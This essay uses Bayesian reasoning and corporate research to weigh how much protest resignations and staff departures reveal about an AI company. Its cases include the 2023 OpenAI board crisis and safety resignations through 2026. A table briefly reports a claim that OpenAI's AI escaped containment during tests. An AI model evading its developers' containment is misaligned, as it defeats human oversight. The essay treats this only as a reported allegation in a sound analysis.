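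More evidence came out in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI went to trial. Toner testified that the directors had objected to Altman's "resistance of board oversight" and his lack of honesty, and that the process began when Sutskever confided his own concerns (Newsday, 2026). Sutskever testified that Altman's behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe and highly capable AI (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026).

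Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in 2022 without any communication with the board. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she had strong reasons to favour Musk's side.

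All this testimony is compatible with WilmerHale's finding. Directors who think the chief executive is hiding things from them may doubt that they could stop a dangerous product, even if they have no complaint about any particular one. Whether that counts as a safety concern depends partly on how the term is defined. The available evidence suggests that the directors saw safety as one purpose of their oversight, but that no specific danger led them to act.

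Sutskever also confirmed that after the dismissal, the remaining directors met with OpenAI's rival Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. They might have considered this because they cared more about cautious management than about OpenAI's independence, or because they had lost their chief executive and were about to lose their staff.

Altman denied the accusations, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer said that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

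On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jurors did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). Even a ruling on the merits would not have had to decide whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman, because Musk was suing over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a for-profit business.

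### The director who signed

Sutskever's signature looked like the most informative one on the list. He had voted for the dismissal and knew the reasons for it, but three days later he was asking for its reversal. That same Monday he wrote, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions" (Fortune, 2023). Many readers would naturally have concluded that he no longer believed the accusations. VentureBeat suggested that he might only have been going along with the other directors when he voted.

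Sutskever's testimony contradicts both interpretations. He said he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. At the directors' request, he had compiled a 52-page document of evidence for what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". In 2026 he confirmed under oath that he had written this, and did not retract it.

Sutskever gave a different reason for changing sides. He backed Altman's return after Microsoft had offered to hire everyone and most of the staff had threatened to leave. He told the court that he did so because he thought OpenAI would not otherwise survive (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* reports that he called the move a "Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt.

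Sutskever's post of 20 November supports his later account that he wanted to save the company. He wrote that he had never meant to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it. He didn't write that Altman had been honest after all. His later testimony also went against his financial interest, since he said that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and damaging its chief executive could have reduced that. But people can invent better motives for themselves afterwards, and this one is flattering. He also now runs a competing company, and his account vindicates his original vote.

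He was probably also under personal pressure. The Irish Times reported that staff had pressed him over the weekend to change his position. Calcalist reported his testimony that he had deliberately avoided the internet that weekend and did not know about the revolt at first. Both accounts can be true if colleagues reached him later or in person.

A likelihood ratio shows how far Sutskever's signature could mislead. To use invented figures, suppose an employee thought there was a 90% chance that he would sign if the board's reasons were bad and a 20% chance if they were good. The employee would then have treated his signature as 4.5 times as likely if the reasons were bad. But if Sutskever would have signed in almost any case to prevent a collapse, the probabilities might have been 95% and 85%, and the ratio would have been only 1.1. In that case, colleagues who made the first estimate would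 have put far too much weight on the name of the one signer who had seen everything.

Sutskever's earlier choices are better evidence of what he thought about Altman. When he wrote the document and voted to dismiss Altman, nobody was threatening to destroy the company if he didn't, and he was risking his position and his friendships. Those choices show that a well-placed insider believed the accusations, though he could still have been mistaken.

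Murati also signed the letter despite doubts about Altman. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had talked about removing Altman, and Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another. She still wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his firing. She said the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever and Murati, the two signers known to have had serious doubts about Altman's honesty, both say they acted to keep the company alive.

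The three directors who held out until Tuesday knew the same reasons for dismissing Altman as Sutskever did. They had no shares in OpenAI, and by Monday night they faced possible lawsuits and opposition from 97% of the staff and the company's largest investor. Most people in that position would have given way sooner if they had privately come to think they were wrong. Their refusal is therefore good evidence that they still believed in their decision, though people also tend to defend choices they have made in public. D'Angelo stayed on the new board, which said in March 2024, after a review, that it had unanimously concluded Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. The review may have changed his mind about Altman, or he may have thought that a second dismissal would do more harm than the first.

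### Which explanations fit

The signers complained that the board had given them no reasons, so private knowledge of those reasons can't explain the letter. The few signers who knew more do not say that this knowledge made them sign.

The total number of signatures is also weak evidence of whether the decision was sound. In the earlier model, a share *m* of the staff sign whatever they know, and the rest follow private evidence that is right 70% of the time. If 97% signed, then *m* was about 0.90 if the decision was unsound and about 0.96 if it was sound. Either way, at least nine in ten people would have signed regardless of their own evidence, and each signature would be only 1.02 to 1.04 times as likely if the decision was unsound as if it was sound. Multiplying the ratios for all 747 signatures would be a mistake, because the total fits a bad decision with slightly less pressure to sign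 as well as it fits a good decision with slightly more, and outsiders had no separate measure of that pressure.

An information cascade, in which employees signed because they took earlier signatures as evidence, is possible but hard to confirm. Employees could see who had already signed, and Sutskever's name gave them a reason to trust the other signers. The directors never released evidence for the dismissal, so it is unknown whether that evidence would have led people to withdraw their names. Signatures kept coming in after Shear promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days, though the promise would have given undecided employees a reason to wait. In the later interviews, employees talked about money and pressure, and the published summaries do not describe anyone reasoning that so many colleagues must be right.

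A coordination motive fits the employees' threat to quit much better. The threat was safe to make and likely to work only if most of the staff joined, and the employees who called it a bluff described it that way.

Pay explains why so many people wanted the same outcome, but it probably can't explain everything. Staff had supported Altman publicly on Saturday, before there was a letter or a job offer, and people who resigned on Friday risked their own shares. A researcher could use the published names to check whether new employees with few shares signed as readily as those who had been there for years. If they did, money mattered less than the interviews suggest.

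There is also strong evidence that employees signed out of anger at the procedure, which they knew about directly. They learned of the dismissal from a public announcement, received no explanation and saw the board appoint two interim chief executives in three days. WilmerHale's criticisms of the process later confirmed much of their complaint. The letter was good evidence of a bad process, but most of that evidence was in its text, and a dozen senior employees could have supplied it without the other 735 signatures.

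These motives reinforced each other, and one person could have had all of them. An employee could be angry about the process, hope to sell shares in December and see everyone nearby signing, without deciding which mattered most. The 747 signatures therefore can't be sorted into those given for money, loyalty or principle. The safest conclusion is that nearly everyone preferred Altman's return to the likely alternative, which by Monday was a company with almost no staff.

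### A board that could not enforce its decision

The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they lost because they could not run OpenAI without its staff. Fortune (2023) credited Nadella's job guarantee with forcing the board to give in, since the whole staff could then leave for Microsoft.

That guarantee left the signers with less to lose, which made their threat more believable but their signatures weaker evidence of how strongly they felt. The directors had to worry about the threat either way. Even if three quarters of the signers had been bluffing, about 190 people would have left, and the resignations of researchers on Friday suggest that some of those leaving would have been among the hardest to replace.

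The directors apparently did not expect any of this. According to WilmerHale, they thought removing Altman would ease the company's management problems. Outsiders have since wondered why the directors did not wait a few weeks for the share sale to close, which would have removed one of the staff's main reasons to revolt. One guess is that the directors feared Altman would find out and remove one of them first. That fear would have been reasonable, since he had already tried to push Toner off the board, but nobody has shown that it explains the timing.

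The staff did not get everything they had demanded. Altman and Brockman returned, Toner and McCauley left the board, and Bret Taylor, one of the two people the signers had suggested, became its chair. But the signers had called for every director to resign, and D'Angelo kept his seat. The company also had to accept an investigation, and Altman did not rejoin the board until it was over.

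## What departures have predicted in other organisations

OpenAI's staff got most of what they wanted in November 2023 by threatening to leave, and hardly anyone had to go, so outsiders couldn't check what a mass departure would have meant. But researchers have studied what followed thousands of departures from other companies and from government.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of such choices. Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives their complaints time to work. Managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave. But if leaving is very easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

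A threat to leave is informative only when the person would leave if managers refused and stay if they agreed. A researcher who has already accepted another job will leave either way, and one who can't afford to leave will stay either way. Outsiders also rarely hear about threats that succeed. If managers fix a problem after a private warning, nobody resigns, so the resignations outsiders see come mostly from disputes where complaining failed. A company without safety resignations may have no serious problems, may handle them well, or may have no employees who would resign over them.

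Hirschman also discussed people who cannot fully escape an organisation by leaving it. An official who resigns over a war, for example, still lives in the country fighting it. Such people may stay because they hope to prevent something worse, and they may feel less able to leave as things deteriorate. Researchers who think AI could cause a global catastrophe are in the same position, because resigning would not protect them from it. They can stay at a company while thinking its work is extremely dangerous.

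### Who stays behind

Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020), in *Quitting in Protest*, modelled American civil servants whose president imposes a policy they dislike. In this model, resigning doesn't change the policy, because somebody else will carry it out. Officials resign to avoid being complicit, but they give up the chance to shape later policies. They leave if taking part would be worse for them than losing that chance.

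In a simplified version, suppose a company's safety rules stand at 0 on a scale where higher numbers are stricter, and a new chief executive loosens them to −4. One researcher wants the rules at 1 and another wants them at 8. The change moves the rules 4 points further from what each of them wants, so taking part is equally unpleasant for both. Suppose there is also a 60% chance that a more cautious executive will later let whoever has stayed write the rules. That chance is worth 0.6 points to the first researcher and 4.8 to the second. Only the second researcher's expected gain exceeds the 4-point loss, so the moderate resigns and the one with stronger views stays.

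In Cameron and de Figueiredo's model, agencies lose their committed moderates as power alternates between presidents with opposing views. They keep people with extreme views and "slackers", who don't care about policy and make little effort to improve it. A few moderates stay under a president they mostly agree with, hoping to make the next policy less extreme.

This seems to contradict Hirschman, who expected the people who cared most to leave first. The difference comes from the prospect of new leadership. Presidents face scheduled elections, but a chief executive can stay for decades, so a worried researcher has less reason to wait. Hirschman's prediction may therefore fit companies better. The model also assumes that a resignation can't change the policy, which is doubtful when a researcher leaves publicly and regulators are paying attention.

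The evidence from real agencies is mixed. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis found that most of the American civil service is stable when presidents change. However, they estimate that in some agencies political factors raise turnover among senior career officials by 30.9% in a president's first three years. Officials in agencies whose views differ from the president's seem the most affected. *Quitting in Protest, but to Where?*, a 2026 conference paper based on LinkedIn data, reports that officials who care about policy disproportionately move to non-profits, where they keep trying to influence it.

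Departures change what outsiders can learn from the people who remain. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 safety researchers are seriously worried. In one year, half of the worried researchers and 10% of the others leave. That leaves 20 worried researchers out of 74, so the worried share falls from 40% to 27% although nobody has changed their mind. If the same rates continue, about 15 people will leave in the second year, compared with 26 in the first. An outsider might take both declines as signs that the company had become safer.

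### Directors who leave early

Listed American companies name their directors in annual statements to shareholders, so departures from their boards are easy to track. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, studied 2,282 firms from 1999 to 2010. In that time, 7,154 independent directors, who were not employees of the firms, left their boards.

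Many of these departures were ordinary retirements, so the economists used facts such as age, other jobs, attendance at meetings and the firm's recent performance to estimate each director's chance of staying another year. They counted a departure as a surprise if that chance was above 75%. About 30% of departures met this definition.

They then checked whether each firm had a bad event in the next 12 months. The last column of the table converts their estimates into approximate likelihood ratios, using the average firm as the starting point.

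| Event within 12 months | Average chance | Increase after a surprise departure | Approximate likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of accounts involving irregularities | 1.57% | 0.4 points | 1.26 |
| Lawsuit alleging securities fraud | 3.78% | 0.9 points | 1.25 |
| Extreme monthly fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 points | 1.11 |
| Any of these, or a badly received takeover | 18.8% | 3.1 points | 1.21 |

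When the economists counted all departures together, they found no significant link with bad events. An outsider who counts how many directors have left a company may therefore learn nothing. They can learn a little by first excluding the expected departures, but a ratio of about 1.2 is still weak evidence.

Directors seldom said what was wrong. The economists looked separately at 361 departures with no other company news around them. Only two of the directors who left by surprise in this group stated a disagreement with management, and most of the others gave no reason or a personal one, such as having too many commitments. Share prices fell by roughly 0.4–0.7% around the announcement of a surprise departure. In the main sample, shares of firms that had lost a director by surprise lagged behind those of firms that had lost none by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a month over the following year,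 so investors had apparently underreacted.

These directors might have left because they saw trouble coming, or their absence might have caused it. To help tell which, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at 124 deaths of directors, since a director who dies has not left in anticipation of a scandal. If losing a director caused trouble, it should have followed these deaths too. The researchers found that the deaths had no such effect on profits or on bad events as a whole, and concluded that the other directors had mostly left because they expected problems. But 124 deaths are too few for a precise estimate, and the researchers could not rule out that losing a director contributed to extreme falls in the share price.

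If this explanation is right, the directors left to protect their reputations or avoid extra work, without intending to warn anyone. Their departures were still informative. Such motives are also a problem for companies that rely on independent directors for oversight, because they give directors a reason to leave when the company needs them most.

### Directors who criticise the company

A director who wants other board seats has a reason to leave quietly. Some decisions of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many American corporate disputes, have also made directors fear personal liability if they resign in protest from a troubled company.

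A few people do speak out when they leave. Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, examined 52 announcements of resignations by outside directors between 1990 and 2003. In half of them, the director claimed to be busy or gave a similar personal reason. Dewally and Peck classed the other half as conflicts, mostly over uncooperative managers, investigations or poor results. They also counted announcements that gave no reason as conflicts, because investors reacted badly to those.

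Share prices fell by 3.1% over three days after a director resigned over a conflict, but did not change significantly after other resignations. The directors who left over conflicts were more likely to work in finance and to have sat on the committees that oversaw the accounts or executive pay. They therefore had the skill and access to notice a problem. Their firms' profits had recently declined, and accounting adjustments that can make profits look better had increased.

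Seven firms left the stock market within six months, and all seven had lost a director over a conflict. Two filed for bankruptcy and another two were acquired. Yet the conflict firms as a group beat the market over those six months and replaced top managers more often. Dewally and Peck think public criticism forced boards to act, though they note that the shares may have been recovering from an earlier fall. They also assumed that a firm's shares matched the market after it was delisted, which could hide heavy losses at the bankrupt firms.

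An angry resignation can be a sign of trouble and also help to end it. If a researcher resigns in public, the company reforms and no disaster follows, the researcher may still have been right.

Dewally and Peck concluded that directors who said they were leaving because they were busy usually were busy. In the larger study, surprise departures came with similar explanations, but bad events were still more common afterwards. A director can be busy and also see that it is a good time to leave a particular company.

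### Ordinary employees

Engineers and middle managers see work that directors see only in summaries. Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu (2020), in *Information Dispersion Across Employees and Stock Returns*, collected the LinkedIn profiles of about a million people who worked at America's largest listed companies between 1985 and 2016. For each company and month, they subtracted the number of people who joined from the number who left and divided the result by the size of the workforce.

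They then calculated that an investor who bought the quarter of companies with the lowest net departures and bet against the quarter with the highest would have earned 0.415% a month, or about 5% a year, after adjusting for common sources of risk. Among companies in their first three years on the stock market, the strategy earned about 1.1% a month. Investors know less about new companies, so they can learn more from what employees do.

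Agrawal and his colleagues doubt that the result comes from executives foreseeing trouble and laying people off, because the executives' own share trades did not follow the same pattern. They also surveyed 2,500 of the people in their data, and about 400 replied. Respondents who had left said that the employer's prospects had generally mattered more to them than personal factors such as family. The flows of engineers, scientists and middle managers predicted returns especially well, apparently because these employees could see costs rising before investors did.

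The researchers added up many separate decisions, so personal reasons for leaving partly cancelled out, which can't happen when an outsider looks at one resignation. The employees' moves also predicted profits, and a company can become more profitable by putting other people at risk.

Employees who stay can reveal information in anonymous reviews of their employers. Campbell and Shang (2021), in *Tone at the Bottom*, used reviews from the website Glassdoor to predict corporate misconduct. They identified words that were more common in reviews of companies that later broke the law than in reviews of similar companies that didn't. They combined these words into a score and tested it on data they had not used to build it. One summary, *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*, reports a sample of more than 4,000 public companies from 2008 to 2016.

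The score improved predictions even after Campbell and Shang accounted for a company's size, performance, press coverage, industry and past violations. It was most useful for predicting misconduct over longer periods at companies with little history of it. It also rose before employees filed whistleblower complaints.

Reviewers could help predict misconduct without recognising it. At Wells Fargo, an American bank whose staff opened about two million fake accounts under pressure to meet sales targets, some reviewers said the targets were hard to reach but still gave the bank four or five stars out of five. Someone who looked only at the ratings would have missed the warning. An AI company's employees may likewise describe rushed tests without thinking of them as a safety problem, so asking what they have seen could be more useful than asking whether they trust the company.

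Employees also differ in how much misconduct they can see. *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* reports that overall satisfaction ratings fell by 0.20 standard deviations while misconduct was going on. The fall was concentrated among older employees, those in the same state as the headquarters and those more likely to be managers. Others may have learned about the misconduct only when the public did.

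*Firm Reputation Following Accounting Frauds* reports that employees earned 5.9% more in the years when financial misconduct was under way. The companies may have been paying people to stay or to keep quiet, or sharing profits that looked larger than they were. In each case, higher pay gives people a reason to stay that is unrelated to whether the company is honest.

### Employees who trusted their own company

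Employees can work at a company every day and still misjudge it. At the end of 2000, staff of the energy company Enron held about 60% of their retirement plan in Enron shares. The company went bankrupt a year later after an accounting scandal, and many of them lost their jobs and their savings. Some of the shares were contributions from Enron that younger employees could not sell, but many employees had also bought shares with their own money.

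Shlomo Benartzi found a similar mistake at other companies in *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock* (2001). Employees put about 10% of their discretionary retirement contributions into their employer's shares where those shares had done worst over the previous ten years, and about 40% where they had done best. These choices did not predict how the shares did afterwards. The employees had apparently looked at the same price history as everyone else and expected the trend to continue.

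Other research on share plans found more evidence that employees' decisions predict how their company will do. Steven Huddart and Mark Lang's *Information Distribution within Firms* (2003) examined when employees exercised stock options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price. It found that the decisions of both junior and senior staff helped predict later returns. Ilona Babenko and Rik Sen's *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?* (2016) found that companies whose ordinary employees bought more shares through purchase plans tended to do better the next year.

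These results may differ because some choices get more attention than others. An employee may set a retirement contribution once and forget it, but has to decide when to exercise an option. Outsiders should therefore give more weight to a recent, deliberate trade than to shares someone has held for years.

Even a deliberate purchase mostly reflects the buyer's opinion about the share price. An AI researcher could expect the company to become enormously valuable and also think it might cause a catastrophe.

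### Who exposes fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who had exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Other sources included journalists, analysts and other regulators.

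In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing significant responsibilities as a result of speaking up. This figure relies on the whistleblowers' own accounts and leaves out anonymous whistleblowers, who may have suffered less. But employees who had read about such cases would have had good reason to keep quiet.

Money made some employees more willing to report fraud. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of fraud cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care employees may also have had better evidence, but the gap suggests that many employees elsewhere kept quiet about what they knew.

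The absence of a whistleblower is only slightly reassuring. Suppose 10% of companies are committing fraud, employees expose 17% of those frauds, and nobody makes a false accusation. Silence is 83% likely at a fraudulent company and certain at an honest one, so it lowers the probability of fraud from 10% to about 8.4%. The true drop would probably be smaller, because some frauds are never discovered and are missing from the data.

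### What one resignation is worth

Serious problems are fairly rare, so an outsider can easily read too much into a resignation. Suppose 10% of firms hide a serious safety problem, and a researcher publicly resigns over safety at 30% of those firms and at 10% of the others. Among 1,000 firms, 100 have the problem, and 30 of those have a resignation. So do 90 of the other 900. Of the 120 firms with a resignation, 30 have the problem, which is 25%. A resignation therefore raises the probability of a hidden problem from 10% to 25%, but the firm still probably doesn't have one.

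A second resignation that would also have a likelihood ratio of 3 on its own raises the probability from 25% to 50% if it is independent of the first. The probability stays at 25% if the second researcher would have followed the first whether or not the firm had a problem. In an intermediate case, if the chance of another resignation after the first is 50% at firms with a problem and 35% at firms without one, the second resignation has a ratio of 1.43 and raises the probability to 32%.

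The table shows how much the answer depends on the starting probability and the quality of the signal. Its second column uses a ratio of 1.2, close to the ratio the study of surprise director departures found for any bad event.

| Probability of a problem beforehand | After one departure with a ratio of 1.2 | After one with a ratio of 3 | After two independent ones with a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
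| 2% | 2.4% | 5.8% | 16% |
| 10% | 12% | 25% | 50% |
| 40% | 44% | 67% | 86% |

What a resignation indicates also depends on the size of the safety staff. Suppose each researcher independently has a 3% chance of resigning publicly in a given year if there is a serious problem, and a 1% chance if there isn't. In a team of ten, at least one resignation is 2.75 times as likely if there is a problem. In a team of 100, it is only 1.5 times as likely, because somebody will probably resign anyway. Exactly one resignation in the team of 100 is mildly reassuring, since it is about 2.5 times as likely if there isn't a problem. Outsiders therefore need to know how many people could have resigned, which news stories about a departure often leave out.

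### Why claims about catastrophe are harder to check

Researchers could estimate these ratios for financial trouble because it is common, usually shows up within a year or two and leaves public records. Fahlenbrach and colleagues could check thousands of company-years for corrected accounts and lawsuits. No comparable dataset links the number of safety resignations at AI companies to whether those companies later caused a global catastrophe.

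Waiting to see whether a warning comes true doesn't help much either. Suppose a researcher resigns because they think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years. If they are right, there is still a 90% chance that no catastrophe will happen in that time. Ten years without one would therefore be weak evidence against their estimate, since that outcome would be only 1.11 times as likely if the risk were zero. The warning might also have led to safeguards that prevented the catastrophe, which outsiders would find hard to distinguish from a false alarm.

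The financial results can't simply be used in place of the missing results on safety resignations. A director can compare a company's accounts with those of many firms that failed, but an AI researcher who predicts an unprecedented disaster has no such cases to learn from. The researcher may still know far more than outsiders about how a model behaves, so the likelihood ratio of a safety resignation could be higher or lower than 1.2.

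Outsiders can check narrower claims much sooner. A departing researcher may say that the company skipped a promised test, cut a team's computing budget or ignored a particular incident. Records and other witnesses can confirm or contradict each of these within months. A researcher who is right about them is a more credible witness about the company, but could still be wrong about how likely a catastrophe is.

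## Safety resignations from AI companies

Some people who resign over safety describe something that has already happened, such as a team losing the resources its managers had promised, while others predict a disaster. The main safety resignations since 2020 include both kinds.

| Departure | What the person could see directly | What leaving cost | Most checkable complaint | Support from other insiders |
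|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders, from OpenAI (2020–2021) | How OpenAI's leaders made decisions | Senior jobs, though their own company later made them very rich | None made public at the time | Former employees, years later |
| Jan Leike, from OpenAI (May 2024) | His own team's budget | Unknown, but Anthropic hired him the same month | His team was short of computing power | Unnamed staff, within days |
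| Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic (February 2026) | Research on safeguards | Unknown | None about a particular decision | Little in public |
| Jacob Coxon, from Anthropic (September 2026) | Model training and his colleagues' opinions | His first Anthropic shares, two months away | His colleagues think AI could kill everyone | Two senior researchers, in part |
| David Robinson, from OpenAI (October 2026) | OpenAI's work on transparency | Unknown | OpenAI failed to contain its AI during tests | The company's own disclosures |

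### Leaving to start a rival

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until December 2020. The next year he, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) cites several former employees who said the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them to control such a powerful technology. Some said Dario Amodei and Sam Altman also had personal conflicts.

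When Dario Amodei left OpenAI, the company announced that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus more on research than on products, and that it supported the move. Neither side publicly described a dispute about safety, so outsiders reading the announcement that week would have seen an ordinary, friendly departure.

The founders' later wealth is weak evidence of their motives. Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026 and has since fallen closer to $1 trillion, but nobody could have counted on that in 2020. The money is a better reason to be cautious about the company's current account of its founding, since being founded over safety is part of its appeal to customers and recruits.

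The founders' decision to start Anthropic is also open to two interpretations. Outsiders might not expect someone who thought OpenAI was moving too fast to build a competitor. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer could succeed commercially. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. People who agree about the danger can disagree about Anthropic's strategy, so the company's growth doesn't show that its founders were insincere when they left OpenAI.

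### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling future systems, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days.

Sutskever and Leike contradicted each other in their farewell messages when they left OpenAI. Sutskever wrote that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AI under its current leaders. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted by the blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026) and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

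Outsiders now have good reason to discount Sutskever's polite departure message. He later testified that he had compiled 52 pages of evidence against Altman only months earlier. A departing executive gives up nothing by being polite, and OpenAI's exit terms at the time gave people a financial reason to be.

Leike's complaint was easier to check. He had run the team and knew directly what it had received. Within a week, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that about half a dozen people familiar with the team said OpenAI had never delivered the promised fifth of its computing power and had repeatedly turned down requests for more. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Altman and Greg Brockman then published a longer defence of OpenAI's safety work.

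All this is strong evidence that OpenAI gave safety research lower priority than it had promised. It is much weaker evidence that any particular model was dangerous, which Leike did not claim.

### Two farewells in February 2026

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within the same week. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, left with plans to study poetry. He wrote in his farewell letter that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He said he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, at Anthropic and elsewhere, but he did not describe a decision that the company had got wrong.

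Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. He had made no accusation specific enough for the company to confirm or deny. His plan to leave the field suggests he was sincere, but outsiders can't work out what he had seen from his sincerity alone.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI the same week over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in The New York Times that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising would give the company a growing incentive to exploit those disclosures. OpenAI had promised that advertisements would not influence answers and that it would not share conversations with advertisers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to respect those promises but worried that later ones might not.

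Hitzig's argument depended very little on private information. Anyone could see the advertisements and compare OpenAI with older companies that had made similar promises, so outsiders can judge the argument without estimating how much she knew.

### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on model capabilities rather than safety. His area was pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from large amounts of data.

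Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly." Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. Coxon also said private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

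Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Coxon was well placed to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. He considered some of Coxon's other claims speculative or outside Coxon's expertise. Marcus rejects the prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2030.

The day after he resigned, Coxon conceded that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). He feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. His charge of irresponsibility was therefore a judgement about racing itself, and outsiders can't check it by looking for a test that Anthropic skipped.

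As far as outsiders can tell, he gave up more by leaving than most people who resign over safety. He told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that its employees receive their first shares after six. On that schedule, he would have received his in early November, about two weeks before the company went public. The number of shares is unknown. Stanciuc reports that he was leaving the industry, so no rival company was going to compensate him for the loss.

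He also kept his shares in OpenAI after accusing it of gambling with people's lives, so he would lose money if the accusation damaged the company. His financial position therefore fits a sincere warning better than an attempt to promote the technology.

Sceptics noticed that The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post. paddo points out that anyone leaving with a message would plan how to deliver it. Others said he had worked at Anthropic for only six weeks or was a Democratic operative. Marcus found no real evidence for the political claim, and suspected that an inaccurate AI-generated profile had led to the false figures about his job.

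Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to the Associated Press, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), which also notes that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Anthropic later told CBS that its safeguards were among the industry's strongest, while OpenAI declined to comment to three news organisations, paddo reports.

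### What his colleagues confirmed

Two Anthropic employees then responded publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science research at the company, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that existing methods can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

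| Coxon's claim | What other insiders wrote or said |
|---|---|
| People who build AI think it could kill everyone | Hubinger and Marks agreed |
| Companies continue because they distrust their rivals | Marks agreed, and also blamed commercial pressure |
| Executives sound calmer in public than in private | Marks wrote that more senior staff are more concerned, which fits the claim without confirming it |
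| Neither company is acting responsibly | Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best |
| The world may need a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities | Two OpenAI safety employees wanted companies to slow down, while Dario Amodei opposed a halt to training |

Their statements are strong evidence for the first claim in the table, because the two men were describing their own views and those of people they work with every day. They are weaker evidence that the danger is real. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5%, or at 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger knows much more than most of those researchers about how current models behave, but his figure is still a personal estimate.

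Neither man clearly confirmed that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. The closest to a general endorsement comes from paddo, who cites Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, as reporting that Marks and another researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". That phrase may or may not cover the charge of irresponsibility.

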